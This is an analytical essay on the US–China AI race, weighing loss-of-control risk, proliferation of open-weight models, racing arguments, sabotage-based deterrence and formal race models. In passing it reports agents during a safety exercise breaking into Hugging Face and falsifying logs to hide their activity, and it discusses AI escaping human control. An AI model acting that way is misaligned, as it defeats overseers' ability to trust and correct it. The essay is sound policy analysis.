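# How a US–China AI race affects loss of control, proliferation and the chance of a negotiated slowdown

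## What the race is, and where the two countries stand

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military power. An AI race is competition in which each side speeds up development because it fears the other will get ahead.

Such a race could change the odds that people lose control of advanced AI, that advanced models spread to states such as North Korea, and that Washington and Beijing agree to slow down. These outcomes also affect one another. A company with a rival close behind has less time to test a model before releasing it, which may make a loss of control more likely. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so anything that speeds up those companies probably also speeds up the spread of advanced models. Each new holder of an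 advanced model could lose control of it, and a slowdown might have to cover that holder too. An agreement that both sides kept would lower the risks of lost control and further spread, but the fear of falling behind makes it harder to sign. Neither government wants terrorists to have these models, though, which gives the two a shared concern to discuss.

### The three outcomes

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution made much the same distinction to VOA, the US state broadcaster, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction matters for the race because keeping a model from people who would misuse it does not help a careful, well-meaning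 developer control it.

Many incidents meet only part of the definition. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Nobody had intended this, which meets half of the definition, but people could still stop the agents.

Proliferation is the spread of advanced AI capability to more states and groups. It can happen by publication, copying, theft or independent development. It often involves the spread of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An "open-weight" model is one whose developer has published the weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch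 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Copying usually means distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Selling access over the internet does not count as proliferation here, because the seller can cut the customer off. Much of the worry about proliferation concerns "rogue states", a contested label for heavily sanctioned countries accused of violating weapons or cyber norms.

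A negotiated slowdown is an agreement between the US and China to develop frontier AI more slowly than each could. Several things that diplomats discuss alongside it are not slowdowns:

- A hotline carries warnings. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 might carry news of an AI agent that had broken into the other country's systems, but it would leave the speed of development alone.
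- An exchange of testing methods could make each side's models safer. It could also make each side more comfortable going fast.
- A ban stops some class of system altogether, where a slowdown only delays it.

A country can also slow down on its own, which American writers now call "pacing". The United States could do this without China's consent or verification (checking that the other party is keeping a deal), but China would be free to carry on.

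### Who is racing, and towards what

Companies run most of the race that governments talk about. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin describes Chinese AI as a fiercely commercial business in which laboratories fight each other for survival far more than they coordinate against America. He writes that neither government knew much about what the Chinese company DeepSeek had invented before its models became famous in January 2025. American firms compete just as fiercely. The top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

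So much of the pressure to hurry would remain even if the other country dropped out. For the same reason, a deal between governments slows nobody down unless each government can bind its own companies. Beijing has shown that it can do this on at least some matters. It requires firms to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and it has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that even the modest incident channel would first need a US rule requiring companies to report serious incidents.

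The value of a lead depends on whether the race has a finish line. If the first country to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work) gains a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on every rival, then arriving a month early could justify almost any risk. If AI is instead a continuing contest, a month's lead gives only about a month's advantage. Graylin takes the second view, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He thinks the contest looks less like an arms race than a race between platforms, in which many can win and wide adoption matters more than the top benchmark score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agrees with him that there is no finish line but disagrees on most other points. Its *2028* (2026) warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point after which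 one side has conclusively won, yet calls for export controls tight enough to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in these controls because they would also hold back its competitors. Even without a finish line, a lead can still compound for a time, and Anthropic expects this to happen once AI does much of the work of building its successors.

Whether China is trying to reach superintelligence at all is a separate dispute.

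### Two games

Two simple game-theory models of the race imply opposite policies. In both, each country either races or holds back. The numbers rank the outcomes for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American payoff first.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

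If China holds back, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The US therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

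The second is the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares apart:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places, so each country now prefers mutual restraint to being the only one to race. Each still does best to race if the other races, but now does best to show restraint if the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

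If the numbers measure value and not just rank, we can calculate how much the US must trust China for restraint to be the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that China restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the US, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 0.5. If being the only one to hold back is a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed 0.9. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up racing if each is frightened enough of being left behind.

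Which table is closer to the truth depends most on what a country gains by racing alone, and next on the chance that it loses control of what it builds. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if the lone racer gains a lasting, decisive advantage, and the stag hunt fits better if its lead disappears within months. If a loss of control counts as 0 and the other entries in the first table stay the same, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of losing control. This falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once *q* passes 25%, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The payoffs are made up, so the 25% is not an estimate, but the calculation shows why people who disagree about the danger of AI also disagree about which game the two countries are in.

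The outcome also depends on whether the game repeats and whether each side can see the other's moves. Graylin objects that the prisoner's dilemma assumes a single round without communication, while real governments watch each other for years. He recommends tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the rival's last move. No strategy is best against every opponent, so he overstates the case when he calls tit-for-tat mathematically optimal. It works only if each side notices cheating soon enough to respond. It also fails if the players know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a betrayal after the game ends, and a finish line in the AI race would be such a round.

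His version of the stag hunt is also a different game from the one above. The stag is superintelligence, which America pursues alone, and the hares are the gains China gets from using ordinary AI in its factories and hospitals. The comparison works only if no country can build superintelligence by itself, and the people he is arguing against believe that one can.

Finally, governments act on the payoffs they believe in. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has said that China remains close enough to the US to think it can catch up, which complicates any talks. American perceptions vary even more. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had China "nanoseconds behind". (Huang wants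 to sell China more chips.)

These beliefs reinforce one another through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Chip controls are a plausible example. Washington restricts exports to protect its lead. Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold China down and invests heavily in its own chip industry, which Washington then treats as a reason to tighten controls. This can happen even if neither side has aggressive aims, and it can lead two countries with stag-hunt preferences to act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

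### The position at the end of 2026

On broad tests, the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best American ones, by the most defensible estimate. Such estimates normally measure how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now, not how long China will take to catch up.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. The scores are imprecise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 152 with a confidence interval of roughly 149 to 157, which overlaps with the interval of 140 to 153 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145 that September. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that the index also likely understates the American lead, because Epoch dates models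 by public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to the American lead to correct for this, which is its author's personal estimate.

In May, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), reached a similar estimate by a different method, reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It used a technique from school testing that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of questions together, drawing on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points, which means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only about two months, and the difference came largely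 from tests that DeepSeek had left out. V4 got 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper.

Claims that China has closed the gap are made regularly. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its wins in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 software-exploitation tasks,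 while the leading models did so in about 20. The testers called these results preliminary, and they cover only hacking, but they show that a model can lead in front-end coding and still be well behind in a more dangerous skill.

In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. That figure compares two scores on one test, LiveBench: 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. It doesn't measure how far behind China is in time, and near the top of a test a couple of points can represent a lot of progress. By late November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had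 recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models somewhat, so not all of that gap is new.

Estimates of compute (the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI) agree on which country is ahead but differ on the size of the lead, partly because they count different things. The figures come from 80,000 Hours; ChinaTalk; AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay by Dan Wang; and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

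| US advantage | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 to 1 | compute of the two countries | AI Futures Project, undated |
| about 7 to 1 | compute capacity of the two countries | Hoover Institution, November 2026 |
| about 9 to 1 | AI compute of the two countries | Parrack, October 2026 |
| about 16 to 1 | compute open to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | Institute for Progress, a think tank, as given by ChinaTalk |
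| about 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours, December 2026 |

The gap between the last two rows reflects how much of China's computing power comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of that power by the end of 2027, through legal purchases, smuggling and, above all, rental in foreign data centres. US policy could therefore change the ratio considerably.

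Spending is just as lopsided, though the figures here are second-hand. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. He puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures overstate the US lead because they leave out much of the money that China channels through state funds.

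China's lag of six to nine months is shorter than its shortage of compute might suggest. The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should by itself give the US a lead of about 13 months, and that China recovers about half of that by distilling American models. Direct evidence on distillation is scarce, so this estimate is rough. If it is roughly right, China's progress depends partly on America's, and today's gap is a poor guide to what would happen if the US slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that researchers should instead estimate how the gap would change under a slowdown.

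## The argument for racing, premise by premise

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", that China was still in contention, and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure, develop superintelligence first, and then use its position to set up an international safety regime. It could use part of its lead to do extra safety work along the way. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the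 most competent people.

The Trump administration has since adopted this language. It put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and in September 2026 the president proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that line as a sign of where American policy stands. Some of his officials have meant something milder by winning. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Unlike Aschenbrenner's race, theirs is a contest for customers, with no finish line that could justify a large risk of catastrophe.

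At its strongest, that version is defensive and requires no wish to dominate anyone. It has five premises:

1. China is racing to superintelligence, or will start.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The winner keeps control of what it has built.
4. The loser cannot stop the leader before it finishes.
5. No agreement to hold back would be trustworthy.

If all five premises hold, the United States must either win or submit, and should go as fast as it can. Advocates also assume that a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but add two points in its favour. AGI under human control could cure diseases and raise incomes, so getting it sooner would be valuable in itself. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study and work with, in which case slowing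 AI progress would also slow safety research.

### China is racing, or will

In April 2026 Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and designed the AI Plus programme for that purpose. According to Transformer, the programme's text does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but commits the state only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

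Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. But their budgets are small for that goal. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that the American approach of training larger language models on more chips will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

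So the Chinese government appears to want useful AI soon, while a few companies would build AGI if they could afford it. This should reassure Washington only somewhat. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, and a country that holds back for lack of means may stop holding back once it has them. Chan describes China's drive for chip self-sufficiency as "Manhattan Project-like", and Chinese suppliers had 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Published plans are also poor evidence about anything a government wants to keep secret.

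The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, claiming that people tied to the United States invented and spread almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues endorse this claim. There is good evidence that many of these people profited from the story. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

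This claim could be true even though it is convenient, and companies have used it for opposite ends, Anthropic to seek tighter chip controls and Nvidia to seek looser ones. The sceptics are also less independent of each other than they look. Both papers by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and their colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, and Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Chan reached a similar view of Chinese policy separately, so his testimony is better evidence.

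The claim that China is racing to superintelligence now is therefore weak. The claim that it will race later is harder to dismiss, but what China does later depends partly on what America does first. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. That is a single anecdote, but it illustrates Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fear that a country can cause the race it says it is responding to.

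### The winner gains a decisive advantage

The usual mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. Once AI systems do most of the designing of their successors, each generation arrives sooner than the last and is better at producing the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think the world will likely make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down.

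Suppose the United States reaches ten times the normal speed of technological progress six months before China does. In those six months, the United States makes five years' worth of ordinary progress. China then speeds up too and is still six months behind, but the gap between the two countries' technologies is now much larger. The leader has about half a year to make its advantage permanent, for example by disabling China's AI projects or its nuclear weapons. If it fails, China gets the same technology and the chance is gone, unless the leader has accelerated again by then.

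Each step of this argument is open to objection. The speed-up may be smaller than assumed, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns and even brilliant designs take time to procure and manufacture. Theft may also erase the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level stops the best-resourced state hackers. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up for the moment, if it has the chips and skill to use them.

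The leader might also be too slow to convert better AI into military power. Military strength depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced slowly. Graylin writes that the American armed forces can take over 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. In the example above, the leader would have lost its advantage before the model was approved. A government that believed it had six months to secure its survival would presumably hurry, but it would then rely on systems it had barely tested.

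China's nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to a decisive advantage. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every warhead. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. If a first strike missed a few dozen warheads, the attacker would still lose several cities. One reply is that nobody can predict what a far more intelligent system could do; Rendall and colleagues compare people who try to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This unpredictability is a reason neither to rule out a decisive advantage nor to count on one.

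Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the advantage may depend on the size of a lead rather than on crossing a threshold. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They admit that none of their objections is conclusive. Automated research could produce very large leads, and AI could help companies protect their models from theft.

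To show how such doubts affect the decision, they start with payoffs that make racing a prisoner's dilemma and revise them three times. The table gives their numbers for one country, followed by two thresholds calculated from them. American restraint is the better choice if the probability that China would hold back when America does is above the threshold. One threshold assumes that China's choice does not depend on America's, and the other assumes that China will certainly race if America does.

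| Payoffs reflect | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Threshold if China decides independently | Threshold if US racing makes China race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the racing argument | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none | 67% |
| + the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none | 33% |
| + doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | none | 33% |
| + the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 20% |

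Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy once they add doubts about a decisive advantage. This is true only of strict dominance. With their revised payoffs, racing is still as good as restraint if China holds back and better if China races, so a country would have no reason to hold back. If China decides independently, that changes only when they also add the gains from cooperation, which depend on an agreement being possible.

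Restraint does much better if China's choice depends on America's. It can then be the better choice even under the payoffs the racing argument assumes, as long as China is more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show little more than an order of preference, so this threshold is only illustrative. But the numbers suggest that China's likely response matters at least as much as the size of the prize.

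### The winner keeps control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions that make winning valuable also make racing dangerous.

An AI system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the country that built it. Losing control of the system would threaten that country's existence, just as a foreign victory would. The system would also have to improve very suddenly to give the country a decisive advantage, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. But sudden improvement leaves developers the least time to notice that something is wrong, and competition shortens that time further.

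Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that the stakes are high, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and their link between speed and danger is theoretical. If engineers could control a superintelligence with near-perfect reliability, racing would carry little of this risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more concrete reason to worry about racing, which also answers the argument that safety research needs advanced systems. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable and probably more dangerous one replaces it. Much of their work is also testing whether a model is dangerous, and a bad result is useful only if the company can stop.

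Advocates of racing have a good reply, which is that if America holds back, China may build the system and lose control of it instead. The choice then depends on how much racing raises the total risk, compared with how much it improves the chance of the right country winning. In a made-up example, somebody is certain to build the system, and an American victory is worth 100, a Chinese victory 20 and a loss of control by anyone 0. Without an American race, each country has an even chance of arriving first and the risk of losing control is 10%. The expected value is then 0.9 × (50 + 10), or 54. Racing raises America's chance of arriving first to 80%, which makes a controlled outcome worth 84 on average. Racing is therefore the better choice in this example unless it pushes the risk of losing control above about 36%.

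The limit on acceptable risk is this high mainly because the calculation places a low value on a Chinese victory. If that value is 60 instead of 20, the limit falls to about 22%. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If they are right, racing could be a mistake even against an opponent who is certain to race, though they do not draw that conclusion.

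Even if a government controlled the system, the public might not. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse, because a government in a hurry would work in secret and consult nobody. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian regime permanent, and an American monopoly on it might do this for an American dictator. If so, the difference between an American victory and a Chinese one is smaller than advocates of racing assume, and calculations like the one above, which compare the two, justify less risk.

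The winner also has to stay in control. A country could control its first superintelligence but lose control of a later one. Or it could gradually hand over decisions to obedient AI systems, because competitors were doing so, until nobody could take those decisions back.

### The loser cannot stop the leader

A country that expected to lose everything might not wait for the race to end. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on this idea a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a Cold War attacker could expect nuclear retaliation. In their theory, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres, and this threat deters every state from trying.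 Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival made its lead insurmountable, and that governments could make the situation more stable.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China would then mount attacks that set American AI back by half a year or more, and a 60% chance that America would give way to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

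His figures also imply a 42% chance that China does serious damage, and a 17% chance that it does so and America refuses to give way. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the premise that the loser cannot stop the leader is only slightly more likely to be true than false, and some of the ways it could fail might end in a major war.

Critics of MAIM doubt that China would know when to act. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American projects closely, since American companies are unlikely to keep them out. But working out what a new system will make possible is much harder than learning that it exists, and many influential people in China doubt that language models lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough might also leave no time to respond, though Delaney thinks this unlikely because progress so far has been fairly steady and an intelligence explosion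 would probably take months at least. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government might instead wrongly decide that a data centre is training a decisive system and fire missiles at it.

It is also unclear what would count as going too far. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but America could approach superintelligence by adding computing power a little at a time, with no single step big enough to start a fight over. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly which intrusion would make NATO open fire, and most likely behave more cautiously as a result. Delaney adds that China could make its limits known by starting with minor sabotage and getting more aggressive if America carried on. This would work only if events moved slowly enough for America to understand the warning and respond.

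America might protect its projects by burying data centres or spreading each model's training over many sites. Delaney replies that most computing power is concentrated in a few vulnerable places, and that China could catch up while America moved it. China might also corrupt a training run with malicious code, or just claim to have done so, which would make it hard for the American armed forces to trust the resulting model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that saboteurs would eventually run out of large targets, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability. They conclude that deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

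Stronger defences would protect a US lead from theft, but they could also make the situation more dangerous by taking away China's mildest way of stopping the US. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, China can only threaten missile strikes, and the target is a nuclear power. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should therefore prefer data centres in remote places, and should not want them to be completely secure against Chinese hackers. People who want to race should prefer the reverse.

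States have gone to war before to stop a rival from becoming too powerful, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in power, and that an intelligence explosion visibly under way would be more alarming than missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the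 world's advanced chips.

Katzke and Futerman observe that an attack would have to come before the system was finished, because afterwards it would be useless. They also think the option of a limited, non-nuclear strike could make war more likely, because China might expect America to respond with restraint. In their view, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or believe they can still win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would have no reason to race. A project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. And if the rivals have good reason to think they can win, the leader cannot be confident of winning.

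A race could cause a war even if nobody attacked a data centre. If AI became good at finding nuclear submarines and launchers, their owners would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before a first strike could destroy them. They would have the same reason if they wrongly believed AI could do this. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether a race or deterrence by sabotage carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

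### No trustworthy agreement is available

Advocates of racing argue that even if both countries are in danger, an agreement to stop would hold back only the side that kept it. Software is easy to copy and hide, so a country that cheated could win before anyone noticed, and nobody could punish it afterwards. Advocates also put little trust in promises about how the winner would behave, since a country with a decisive advantage could break them without being punished.

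Advocates of racing have to show that no practical system of checks would give enough warning for the other side to respond, not just that an agreement would be difficult. Katzke and Futerman disagree with them. They expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has historically worked under those conditions. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with much less to look for.

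### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument can hold without the premise that China is racing now, which is the least well supported of the five. If the prize is large enough, a modest chance that China will race later may justify preparing. But America could prepare without racing, by improving its security, watching for a Chinese project and keeping the ability to accelerate. None of these would give China the same reason to start racing that an American race would.

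The argument for racing depends on the premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Without such an advantage, the country that came second would be worse off but would survive, and avoiding that outcome does not justify accepting a serious risk of human extinction.

Yet the more decisive the advantage, the less likely it seems that the winner will keep control of its AI and that the loser will not interfere. The argument for racing requires AI to improve too fast for China to respond but slowly enough for engineers to control it. It also requires the Chinese government to take superintelligence seriously enough to race for it, but not seriously enough to sabotage an American project. These conditions could all hold, but only in a narrow range of circumstances. Of the argument's essential premises, those about control and sabotage are the weakest.

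The weakness of these premises does not prove that America should hold back. Someone who thinks that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, and that China will race whatever America does, can reasonably accept considerable danger to prevent that victory. This case for racing depends heavily on there being no agreement that would stop both countries.

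## How competition changes the risk of loss of control

Safety work slows a developer down, so a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to do less of it. Several formal models of technology races start from this trade-off. They can show which changes make a race more dangerous, but not how likely a loss of control is, because their payoffs are invented. Their results differ on whether a larger lead reduces the danger.

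### Lead and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, such as a loss of control.

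A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. Here *e* measures enmity, or how much worse a rival's win is for the team than its own. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*.

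1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − *d* to the laggard, since that is the chance that its own AI would work.
3. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − *e*.
4. The laggard prefers to overtake if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.
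5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is above 1.

The leader's safety is thus its lead divided by the laggard's enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the intermediate algebra. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a limiting case of a more general model.

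With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.5.

In the first case, the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.05, accepting a 95% risk of disaster, and this stops the leader from being any more careful. The leader still wins, as it would if both teams chose complete safety, so in this model cutting corners makes the race far more dangerous without changing the winner. Complete safety would quadruple both teams' payoffs, from 0.25 to 1 for the leader and from 0.05 to 0.2 for the laggard. They cannot reach that outcome without an agreement, because the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and raise its payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.8.

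A lead of 0.2 means that the leader could do a fifth of the work needed for complete safety and still draw level with a rival that did none. The American lead is hard to translate into the model because nobody knows how long complete safety would take, or whether any amount of work would achieve it. If America is eight months ahead and complete safety would delay a system by two years, America's lead is about 0.33, and with an enmity of 0.8 its safety is about 0.42. If complete safety took only eight months, the same lead would be enough for America to be completely safe.

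### A policy that raises both

Some policies, possibly including chip controls, widen the leader's lead but also deepen the laggard's enmity. They make the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. For example, if the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.25. Doubling both leaves safety at 0.25. If enmity doubles but the lead grows by only half, to 0.15, safety falls to 0.19.

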